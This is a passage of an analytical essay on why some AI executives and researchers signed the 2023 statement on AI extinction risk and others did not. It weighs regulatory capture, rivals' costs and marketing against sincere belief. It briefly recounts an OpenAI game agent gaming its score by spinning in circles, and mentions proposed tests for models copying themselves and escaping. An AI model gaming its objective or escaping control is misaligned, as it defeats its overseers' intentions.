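The two sides disagreed most over whether anyone knew the design. The giant auto-fill tool Clegg described is plainly not a design for a superhuman mind. LeCun doubted that language models could lead to one, and in April 2026 he still thought machines that rival humans were a long way off, according to Brown University (2026). But Zuckerberg was much less sure. He told Fridman that the industry might be only a couple of big steps from something like general intelligence, or might wait five, ten or fifteen years for its next breakthrough. He guessed that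 breakthroughs would come slowly, but said the "error bars" were very wide. If nobody knows how far away the design is, "premature" is too confident a word.

In Paris, LeCun said that asking how to make AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented it. In other posts he used the turbojet in 1920 and the airliner in 1890. Some safety work clearly does need a design, since nobody could have written a maintenance manual for a jet engine before jet engines existed. But the choice of year matters, because the first turbojet aircraft flew in 1939. If AI in 2023 was where jet engines were in 1930, the dangerous version was nine years away, which is not long for governments to reach agreement.

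Hendrycks had also asked for guardrails and institutions. Governments can set up an inspection agency or start negotiating a treaty without knowing how the machine will work. Zuckerberg agreed with him on this point, perhaps unintentionally, when he said that the industry needed to make progress on governing autonomy *before* building systems that make many decisions on their own. LeCun's argument rules out safety work that comes before the design.

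I think the argument is weakest in its claim about time. Waiting for the first credible design is reasonable only if learning to make such a system safe takes less time than getting from that design to the first dangerous system. LeCun believed that getting from one to the other would take a long time. He thought it "utterly impossible" for AI to leap suddenly from modest ability to overwhelming power, and expected engineers to build prototypes, try them on a small scale and repair the faults. He thought mistakes might hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but would not wipe out humanity.

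Schneier, who signed the statement, agreed with LeCun about this. He expected to see any new security risks coming long before they arrived, and quoted a joke by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that grumpy machines and annoying machines would turn up before belligerent ones. LeCun's argument is fairly persuasive to readers who share that expectation, but readers who don't will find the turbojet a poor comparison, because an engine that explodes kills the people on one aircraft and investigators can study the wreckage. The method works only if every early failure is small enough to survive, which is the point in dispute.

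LeCun's other safeguard was that engineers who found a design unsafe would not build it. That works only if they find out in time and everyone else holds back too. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought the signers themselves showed how hard it is to hold back. IT Brew quoted her as saying that "because of competitive pressures" they kept working on a technology they had called potentially fatal.

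Gomez had a different objection. He thought a takeover was so unlikely that it would still be a waste of attention later. If the chance is one in a million, the expected deaths are 8,000, compared with 80 million if the chance is 1%. At the lower figure, bad medical advice from chatbots might well be the more urgent problem. Arguments for preparing early can't persuade someone who holds that view. The signers would have had to convince him that the probability was higher, which they could not do in a 22-word sentence.

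### Distant dangers and present ones

Zuckerberg and Gomez also argued that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms. This argument doesn't depend on how far off superintelligence is. Someone could believe the danger is real and still think a company's safety staff should spend their time on scams.

There is some evidence for the effect in the press. IT Brew reported that an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found that AI coverage focused disproportionately on existential risks compared with AI's contributions to inequality and other short-term harms. But that evidence is about newspapers, and nobody has shown that Meta or any other company did less about fraud because its managers were thinking about extinction.

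Hendrycks had answered the objection in the press release, before Zuckerberg or Gomez raised it. He listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks and said that governments and the industry also needed to confront the risk to human existence. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote that he had earlier discussed discrimination by AI systems and the concentration of power in a few hands. He added that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". His record shows that one person can take both kinds of harm seriously, though newspapers and parliaments have less room to address both.

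## The explanation from commercial interest

Public fear of a product can make money for the company that sells it, and several critics thought this explained the signatures better than the signers' beliefs did. They had in mind at least four ways a company could profit from that fear. Each would have given a different set of executives a reason to sign, so we can compare each with the names on the list.

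### Four ways a warning could pay

Regulatory capture happens when rules that should restrain companies come to serve them instead. The idea goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that he never used the phrase in his 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*. The article argued that industries usually acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Stigler thought companies often prefer protection from newcomers to cash subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline in the United States, had not allowed a single new trunk line since Congress created it in 1938.

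Stigler also described industries using the state to hinder substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s, American railways were losing freight to lorries. Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Companies that sell access to closed AI models face a similar threat from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If capture explains the statement, the signers should be leaders of established companies that sell closed models, and newcomers and open-weight developers should not have signed.

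An essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler claimed too much, and lists his most famous line first among his article's weaknesses. Stigler also noticed that politics often helps small firms. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%. A law on AI could likewise have included generous exemptions for start-ups.

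A company can also gain from a rule that nobody has captured. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that a firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs even if they stay in business, since high-cost firms are easier to compete against. The rule may apply equally to everyone and do some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe far more easily than small ones can, and the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. On this account, the signers should be the companies that would find the expected rules cheapest to follow.

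Also in 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described the political side of this as an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they gained Sunday's customers. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans. A warning about AI that fitted Yandle's description would be signed by many sincere academics and a few executives who stood to gain. The CAIS list does look like that, but it would look the same if the executives were sincere too.

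A simpler explanation is that signing was advertising. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI" was good marketing for Altman, and the Los Angeles Times quoted him on the day the statement was launched. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, called the statement a "look at me" by software people, according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). Customers and investors may assume that a product that might end the world can also do routine work such as writing reports. But nearly every company selling AI would have this motive, and it would be strongest for small companies short of attention, so if advertising explained the signatures, the list should include many more executives than it does.

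Other critics thought the warning drew attention away from present harms. An essay in Undark predicted that a campaign against extinction would produce vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs, which would cost the industry very little compared with reversing AI's existing effects on jobs, inequality and the environment. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the statement was released, that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. If distraction was the aim, the companies facing the most complaints should have been the keenest to sign. Meta had faced years of complaints about its social networks and so had more reason to want a distraction than almost any other company, but its leaders didn't sign, and Zuckerberg complained that the focus on extinction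 was a distraction.

### A licence with invented numbers

Regulatory capture and raising rivals' costs both work as explanations only if there is a rule that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. The rule critics usually had in mind was a licence requirement for training powerful models.

If tests, audits and paperwork for a licence cost every applicant $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $1 billion would spend 2% of it on them. A company with revenue of $10 million would owe twice its revenue and have to close unless investors paid the bill. AI start-ups such as Anthropic relied largely on investors' money in 2023, so a licence would have been hardest on companies that couldn't raise money, whatever their sales.

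The licence is a fixed cost, the same however much a company sells. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that earlier theory focused on variable costs, such as wages, which grow with output. Higher wages make each sale more expensive for a rival, so the rival raises its prices and the large company can follow. A flat fee doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so a rival that can pay it will compete about as hard as before. The large company therefore gains mainly from rivals that leave the market or never enter it.

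Suppose the large company keeps 50 cents of profit from every extra dollar of sales. It needs $40 million of extra sales to recover the fee, which equals the total sales of four of the small companies. If the licence forces ten of them to close and the large company wins half their customers, it gains $50 million of sales and $25 million of profit, or $5 million after the fee. That is a poor reward for a political campaign. The reward is much bigger if one of the ten would have grown enough to take $300 million of the large company's sales. Keeping that rival out would save $150 million of profit a year, or $130 million after the fee. An executive with this motive would have been worrying about a rival that might emerge within five years, as Google's managers had good reason to do after ChatGPT.

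### How much one sentence could add

An executive who signed for the sake of a licence could count only the increase in its probability as a benefit of signing. If the statement raised the chance from 10% to 11%, the expected gain would be one-hundredth of the full amount, or $50,000 a year in the modest case and $1.3 million if the licence stopped a serious rival. Signing was free, so either gain would be worth having.

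But the statement didn't mention licensing, and people who feared extinction might prefer a ban. Suppose the statement also raised the chance of a ban by a tenth of a percentage point, and a ban would cost the company $500 million of profit a year. The expected loss would be $500,000, ten times the modest gain. A purely selfish executive could have signed or not, depending on guesses about future rivals and the mood of politicians.

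One percentage point may be too high for the United States, where senators already had the idea of licensing. At a hearing on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the launch, Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker all supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Politicians also knew about the fear of extinction. Lazar and colleagues noted that 10 Downing Street had already invoked the risk and that a White House strategy document on AI had mentioned it. The statement could still add respectability, since Hinton and Bengio were much more convincing Baptists than any chief executive.

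No American licensing agency followed. In July 2026, Hassabis was still promoting a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He had found the Trump administration receptive, though it had preferred to leave AI alone until a scare over Mythos, an Anthropic model. Evidence of what a model could do seems to have moved Washington more than the statement did. Some of the 2023 signers may have expected quicker results.

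### Altman's request for a licence

The best evidence for a commercial motive is that the most famous signer, Sam Altman, had just asked Congress for a licensing system. Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, is a rush transcript of the May hearing. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. Senator Booker asked him whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control the technology. Altman saw dangers but also a benefit, since governments would have fewer companies to watch.

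Other parts of his testimony don't fit the capture explanation well. He said the licence was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not current models. He wanted lawmakers to leave start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers room to work. He warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't", and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Under such a law, the $10 million company in the example would pay nothing, and OpenAI would have volunteered for a cost that most of its small competitors would avoid.

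A witness can easily praise start-ups, and Congress might have written a harsher law. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Sam Altman, warned of regulatory capture, in which rules look like action but impose so many burdens that "only the big players can do it". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, also worried that rules could help big companies get bigger. Senators who heard this had been given reason to be suspicious of a chief executive asking for regulation.

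The licence Altman proposed could still have hurt one large rival, Meta, which could afford to train models above any likely threshold but was giving its models away. An agency can order a company to switch off a closed model, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. A licence that the government could withdraw would therefore have been a much bigger problem for Meta than for OpenAI, even if both paid the same fee.

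Altman also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and earned only enough for health insurance. That weakens the simplest version of the charge, that he signed to enrich himself, though people want their companies to win for reasons other than money.

Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. IBM could easily have afforded a licence. Its position is hard to explain if established companies generally want barriers to entry, as Stigler held, unless IBM thought its position in frontier AI was too small to be worth protecting.

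### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

While Altman toured the world's capitals asking for regulation, the European Union was writing its AI Act, which placed the heaviest duties, including transparency and human oversight, on systems classed as "high risk". Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom-of-information requests to show that OpenAI had tried to keep its own products out of that class.

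Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the EU's proposed AI Act would treat general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks, as high-risk by default. In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in risky ways. The company opposed an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also asked for exceptions in employment and education, so that a model could draft job descriptions or exam questions without falling under the strictest rules.

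Much of this happened. The version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". That doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the changes, because Google had lobbied for similar ones, as had Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the law's goals. In May 2023, the month of the statement, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply, then said it had no plans to leave.

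The lobbying is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it's poor evidence that the company wanted to raise its rivals' costs. A company with that aim would have welcomed expensive duties on every maker of a general-purpose model, whereas OpenAI tried to avoid them. Its conduct fits better with wanting light rules on the products it was selling and strict rules on products that didn't exist yet. According to Lovely, Altman told a panel in November 2023 that "current models are fine" and probably wouldn't need heavy regulation for another couple of generations. Worry about extinction is commercially useful if it postpones regulation until after the revenue has come in.

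A sincere person who thinks GPT-3 is harmless but a superhuman successor could kill everyone would also want light rules now and a strict licence later. The request about job descriptions is harder to defend on those grounds, because a model can discriminate against job applicants without being superhuman. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summarised the paper's message as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to let the law require them as a minimum.

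Academic work on capture in AI supports the view that companies mostly want less regulation. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would leave the United States with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Rules that guarded against extinction but neglected discrimination would be an example of the last. Fifteen of the experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, as a way companies get what they want. The statement was openly an attempt to set the agenda, whatever its signers' motives, so the worry about lopsided rules applies to it more directly than the worry about licences does.

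### Meta's interest in staying out

Critics usually applied the commercial explanation to the signers, but it may better explain why Meta's leaders did not sign. By 2023 Meta was one of the largest developers of open-weight models, and a law requiring developers to control who uses their models would have forced it to change how it released them. Its leaders therefore had good reason to avoid a statement that might encourage such a law.

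Zuckerberg first met Musk at a dinner in Palo Alto in 2014, which Cade Metz describes in a passage of *Genius Makers* that Lovely reprints. Zuckerberg had invited LeCun and two other Facebook colleagues to help persuade Musk that a neural network was a long way from superintelligence. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with their sudden push into AI. Musk answered that AI might go from harmless to dangerous before anyone noticed. In 2016, an interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical". He said that people had built planes before they worked on flight safety, and would never have built one if they had put safety first.

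Zuckerberg therefore held this view years before Meta had an open-weight language model to protect, so the open-weight business can't have caused it. The view may even have encouraged the business, because a company whose leaders think extinction is fanciful has less reason to keep its models closed. The 2014 dinner does suggest an older and broader interest in keeping regulators away from AI. Almost every large technology company shares that interest, which makes it an obvious reason for their chief executives not to sign.

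### The quarrel of October 2023

In late October 2023, just before the British government's summit on AI safety, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and once taught Altman at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies, which he did not name, were creating fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open source. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported that he called the fear "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would badly damage open-source developers. In his June letter *Existential risk I don't get it*, he had compared the alarm to old panics over elevators and cars, though he admitted that prominent scientists shared it. Panic and lobbying are different explanations, and the second needs evidence about particular people.

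On 29 October, LeCun accused Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying", according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*. He wrote that if their campaign succeeded, regulation would wipe out open-source AI and "a small number of companies will control AI". He also thought they were helping people who wanted to ban highly advanced AI, which would be odd for a profit-seeking company to do.

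Hassabis answered two days later that he disagreed with most of this and that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He divided the dangers into present harms (such as deepfakes), misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of keeping very capable systems under control. He wanted to discuss regulation before "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". This explains why he spoke early, but it doesn't answer LeCun's point about who would benefit. Google DeepMind was advising the British government on AI at the time, so it already had the kind of access that raises concerns about capture.

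A policy's benefit to the people who recommend it isn't enough reason to dismiss them. Meta stood to gain from the freedom LeCun recommended, so we would also have to dismiss him. His prediction deserves more attention than his accusation, because heavy rules on open models could leave a few companies in control even if Hassabis was sincere.

Hinton gave the most effective reply to Ng, writing that the theory of a big-tech conspiracy didn't fit the fact that he had left Google "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". Giving up a senior job at a leading AI company is a costly signal in the sense described earlier, unlike a signature that requires no sacrifice. Hinton's resignation disproves any claim that companies invented the fear, but it isn't evidence about Altman's motives.

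LeCun seems to have accepted the distinction. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. In Yandle's terms, he was calling them Baptists. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, spoke more harshly, calling the belief a "quasi-religious ideology" that big technology companies were using to promote their products. All three positions allow for sincere scientists, and the disagreement is about whether the executives who signed with them were also sincere.

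### Lovely's argument from the silent chiefs

Lovely made the most thorough case against the commercial explanation in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a December 2024 essay in his newsletter, Obsolete. He argued that if fear of extinction served the big technology companies, their executives should be its loudest promoters, so he looked up what each of them had said.

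Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, each worth more than a trillion dollars, and all had prospered since the release of ChatGPT. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. Lovely found that, of their current leaders, only Musk had said explicitly that AI might end humanity. Bezos had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. When a television interviewer asked Cook about extinction in June 2023, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question. Jassy told shareholders about the benefits of AI but didn't mention extinction. Lovely found no public remark about extinction from C.C. Wei, whose company TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips, or from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. The other co-founder, Larry Page, reportedly accepted in private that AI might replace humans and didn't mind.

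He added that the executives who had sounded the alarm became calmer as their companies grew. Altman, who had written about the danger since 2015, said in a November 2023 interview that he didn't think we would all go extinct. His September 2024 essay on the future of AI discussed disruption to jobs but did not mention extinction. In October 2023, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. A year later he told an interviewer that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". Lovely blamed pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. He thought that if the companies had ever needed doomsday fears to attract money and engineers, they no longer did. If those fears had been good advertising, we would expect the executives to have voiced them more as their companies had more to sell.

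A commenter on the copy of the essay that The Obsolete Newsletter posted to the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that Altman might have exaggerated the danger to win funding and support for OpenAI, then played it down once ignoring safety became more profitable. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible and thought OpenAI had gained the most from the hype, but he guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015. The timing doesn't fit the commenter's theory very well. When Altman signed the statement, OpenAI already had one of the most talked-about products in the world and billions of dollars from Microsoft, so it hardly needed a non-profit's list to attract attention. Altman had also begun asking for regulation, which start-ups don't need to do to raise money.

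A company could also profit by staying silent. Microsoft could have benefited from OpenAI's warnings while Nadella talked cheerfully about abundance. *Open (For Business)*, a paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Whittaker that a reader of Lovely's essay quoted, describes something similar. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, lobbied for open-source AI, while OpenAI argued that models above a certain threshold shouldn't be open, and Microsoft had a stake in both positions. But a company can benefit this way only if someone else gives the warnings, so this can't explain why executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed.

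Lovely's argument is strong against the claim that big technology companies as a group promoted the fear of extinction from AI, but weaker against the claim that three or four of them did. Apple gains nothing if OpenAI captures a regulator, so we can't infer what Altman wanted from Cook's silence.

### Whether only closed frontier companies stood to gain

A defender of the commercial explanation can therefore narrow it to companies selling closed frontier models, since perhaps only they expected to gain from a licence that kept others out. This version makes a clear prediction for most of the companies in the dispute.

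| Company | Its models in May 2023 | Prediction | Senior leader on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Closed, at the frontier | Sign | Yes, including the chief executives |
| Google outside DeepMind, Microsoft | Closed, at the frontier (Microsoft sold OpenAI's) | Sign | Yes, but not the chief executives |
| Inflection AI | Closed, behind the frontier | Unclear | Yes, the chief executive |
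| Cohere, Amazon | Closed, behind the frontier | Unclear | Not found |
| Meta, Hugging Face | Mainly open-weight | Stay out | Not found |
| Stability AI | Mainly open-weight | Stay out | Yes, the chief executive |

The prediction is plainly wrong for only one of the clear cases, Stability AI, which is some evidence that commercial interest mattered. But the founders of the three companies in the first row had also talked about superhuman AI for longest, so belief predicts those companies' signatures equally well.

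Commercial interest explains Google and Microsoft less well than the table suggests. Their chief executives, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, answered to shareholders for profits, and neither signed. The people who signed from the two companies worked in research, engineering and responsible AI, and had less responsibility for profits.

Inflection AI, Cohere and Amazon, which were behind the frontier, are also a problem for this explanation. All three had closed models, and none was sure to gain an advantage from licensing. Suleyman of Inflection signed, Gomez of Cohere called the whole debate a waste of time, and no Amazon leader is on the list. Commercial interest doesn't explain why Suleyman and Gomez, who both ran well-funded start-ups, reacted so differently.

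### Stability AI

Stability AI is the hardest case for the explanations based on regulatory capture and raising rivals' costs. The London company became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. It was much smaller than Google or Microsoft, and its business depended on being free to publish its models. If the statement was a step towards licences that would drive out open-weight developers, Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, was acting against his own company's interests by signing it.

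His signature on the March pause letter is easier to explain by self-interest. Stability AI had no model close to GPT-4, so a six-month pause would have done it little harm and given it time to catch up. The same applies to other signers of the letter who were behind OpenAI, including Musk, who was setting up xAI at the time.

The May statement offered Mostaque no such advantage. He may have wanted publicity for his small company, and he may also have hoped to draw attention away from present complaints, since Getty Images was already suing Stability AI for using its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. His signing therefore fits both the advertising and distraction explanations. He may also simply have been worried, as his two signatures would suggest if he ran any other kind of organisation.

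Mostaque's signature is hard to reconcile with the claim that executives signed to bring in licences. If people in the industry expected the statement to lead to rules against open models, Mostaque signed against his company's interest, and the explanation fails for at least one chief executive. If they didn't expect such rules, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had no prospect of gaining them by signing. A defender could reply that Mostaque misjudged the politics, or that he trusted Altman's promise to spare smaller developers. But if that promise was reliable, licences would not have kept small competitors out, and the large companies would have gained much less from them than their critics supposed.

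## The explanation from belief

Mostaque's signature makes sense if he was simply worried, and worry might explain the rest of the list too. On this account, executives signed if they thought the extinction risk was real and stayed out if they did not. Remarks from 2023 are poor evidence of private belief, because almost anything an AI executive said in public that year could affect investors, customers or lawmakers. What the same people said before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 is more useful, because they had less money at stake and few of them can have expected anyone to cite their words in an argument about an open letter.

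### What the signers had said before 2023

In February 2015 Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and OpenAI was ten months from its launch. He opened a post on his personal blog, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everybody. He feared that a machine pursuing some unrelated goal would use up resources that people need, much as we wash bacteria off our hands without wishing them ill. He recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He also criticised people who agreed that such a machine would be very dangerous but assumed it was impossible or far away, calling this "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

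In a second post, reprinted on the LessWrong page *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman asked governments to regulate the development of such machines through a new agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and outsiders would review parts of the code. Past a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers not connected to any network. He repeated much of this in his Senate testimony of May 2023, proposing a new agency, safety tests and outside audits. Altman had written the 2015 outline before OpenAI existed, though critics heard the testimony as a bid to protect the company. A commenter on the LessWrong page noted that in 2015 he had no "personal financial or reputational stake" in the technology.

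The commenter was a little too generous. Altman's job was to fund start-ups, and he may already have been thinking about an AI laboratory. In the second post, he wrote that in an ideal world regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up ...", a view that suits a future founder very well. That summer, as Lovely records, he also joked that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The joke makes it hard to judge how seriously he took the danger. Still, the posts are long and specific, were of no obvious use to him at the time, and describe the same danger as the statement he signed eight years later.

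Altman's behaviour in May 2023 supports the same conclusion. In January he had described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". Lovely notes that he did not mention extinction when senators asked him a similar question under oath. If he had been using fear of extinction to win a licensing law, he would have had good reason to raise it at the hearing.

Altman thanked Dario Amodei "especially" for reading drafts of both posts. In 2016 Amodei and Chris Olah, then both at Google, led a paper on practical problems in AI safety, with John Schulman among their co-authors, and all three later signed the statement. The paper dealt with accidents on the scale of a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, so on its own it is weak evidence of a fear of extinction. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, keeps a dated list of what AI leaders have said about the danger, and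 its entry for July 2017 is more relevant. It quotes Amodei on Bostrom's fear that AGI could destroy humanity: "I can’t see any reason in principle why that couldn’t ..." The list also includes a 2019 remark in which Ilya Sutskever compared how a very powerful AI might treat people to how people treat animals. ControlAI picks out alarming remarks, so its list doesn't show how often the same people sounded relaxed.

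Part of their worry came from what they had seen AI systems do. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI trained to score as many points as it could in a boat-racing game. The boat kept scoring by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Altman had written in 2015 that programs often reach their targets in ways nobody predicted, which he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory. The boat's cheating was harmless, but people who feared extinction thought that a far more capable system might cheat in the same way when nobody could stop it.

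Shane Legg's record goes back furthest. In 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, he gave an interview that NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes as very candid about the risks. Asked how likely badly made AI was to lead to human extinction, he put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, with an engineered pathogen close behind, and gave even odds that human-level AI would arrive by 2028.

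In the same interview, Legg said that nobody agreed on how a human-level AI would work, so it was hard to see how to make one safe, and that abstract analysis without that understanding would be "very shaky". LeCun might have said the same in 2023. Both men thought much safety work has to wait for a design, but Legg signed anyway, most likely because he expected the design soon. In May 2023, the date by which he gave human-level AI even odds of arriving was only five years away.

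Demis Hassabis took a middle position. Metz reported that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme, and quoted him as saying, "We need to use the downtime, when things are calm, to prepare". That is close to what the statement asked for. The DeepMind founders had also acted on their worry before Google bought the company in 2014. According to the passage of Metz's book *Genius Makers* that Lovely reprints, they refused to sell without a guarantee that an independent ethics board would oversee their AGI, and Zuckerberg balked when they told him. Founders who thought the danger imaginary would have had little reason to put off a rich buyer over it, so the condition is stronger evidence of concern than any signature in 2023. It would also have helped them keep control of their laboratory after a sale, so they may have wanted it for that reason too.

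### Microsoft's signers

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had spent years telling people not to worry. In 2008 and 2009 he and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, chaired a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. Their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested that scientists explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were, but it also favoured more research on checking how complex systems behave.

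Horvitz's view had changed little by January 2015. BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* quoted him on the fear that people would lose control of some kinds of intelligence: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The same week, Bill Gates said he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were not concerned, according to The Robot Report. Gates and Horvitz both later signed the 2023 statement.

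Horvitz may have changed his mind. Selman recalled in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the 2009 panel had seen no great urgency and that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. But Horvitz was still reassuring the public six years after the panel met, so any change of mind came later. In the spring of 2023 he told Fortune that it was "reasonable" for people to be concerned, but that the right response was to "jump in, as opposed to pause", according to Jackson, in *Microsoft's chief scientific officer says there's no need for a pause*. Someone with those views could sign the statement without changing his mind, as long as he thought a small chance of extinction was worth guarding against. The panel's call for more research already leaned toward that view.

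The beliefs of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's other senior signer, are less clear. A year before the statement, he argued for regulation in a Tech Brew interview about developing AI responsibly, *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott thinks AI should be regulated* (2022). Many people want AI regulated because of bias or privacy, so his support for regulation is weak evidence that he feared extinction.

### What Zuckerberg and Bezos had said

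Zuckerberg tried to calm Musk's fears at a dinner that Metz dated to 19 November 2014. Three months earlier, Musk had tweeted that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". According to LeCun, who was there, Musk told the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that nobody present could quite tell whether Musk meant it or was posturing for some other purpose.

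Zuckerberg's best-known answer, "more hysterical", is weaker evidence than it sounds because the interviewer supplied the word "hysterical". *Il punto di vista di Mark* (2016), a post on the Italian blog mantellini.it, reproduces the exchange. The interviewer, Mathias Döpfner of the German publisher Axel Springer, described Musk's fear that machines might one day dominate the human brain and asked whether it was valid or hysterical. Elsewhere in the interview, Zuckerberg said that machines would go on serving humans "unless we really mess something up", which leaves open how likely that is.

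He was blunter in July 2017, when he said in a live video that Musk's warnings were "pretty irresponsible" because panic could delay self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". In April 2018 Zuckerberg acknowledged to Congress that many AI systems made decisions in ways people didn't really understand, and he called this a central question for the next decade. So for years before the statement, he took the opacity of AI seriously but dismissed talk of doom. His answers to Lex Fridman in June 2023 were milder but consistent with this.

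LeCun's expectations about how fast AI would progress may have mattered too. In January 2016, DeepMind announced that its AlphaGo system had beaten a professional Go player. Metz reported that LeCun had called such a machine unlikely two weeks before the announcement. Legg had given even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and two people with such different expectations probably did not feel equally anxious.

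The Bush Center's *The Big Disrupters* dates Jeff Bezos's remark about an AI overlord to a forum on 20 April 2018. CIO Dive reported that he also told the audience he was concerned about autonomous weapons. That March, at a conference Bezos and Amazon organised in Palm Springs, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the writer Sam Harris debated the danger of superintelligence. When Harris warned that an arms race would leave researchers too little time for safety, Brooks answered, "This is something you have made up". Metz does not say whether Bezos attended the debate.

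Neither Andy Jassy, who succeeded Jeff Bezos at Amazon, nor Tim Cook at Apple is known to have commented on extinction before 2023. Among the chief executives who did not sign, only Zuckerberg and Musk had a long public record on the question, and they had taken opposite sides.

### How much a signature should change our view

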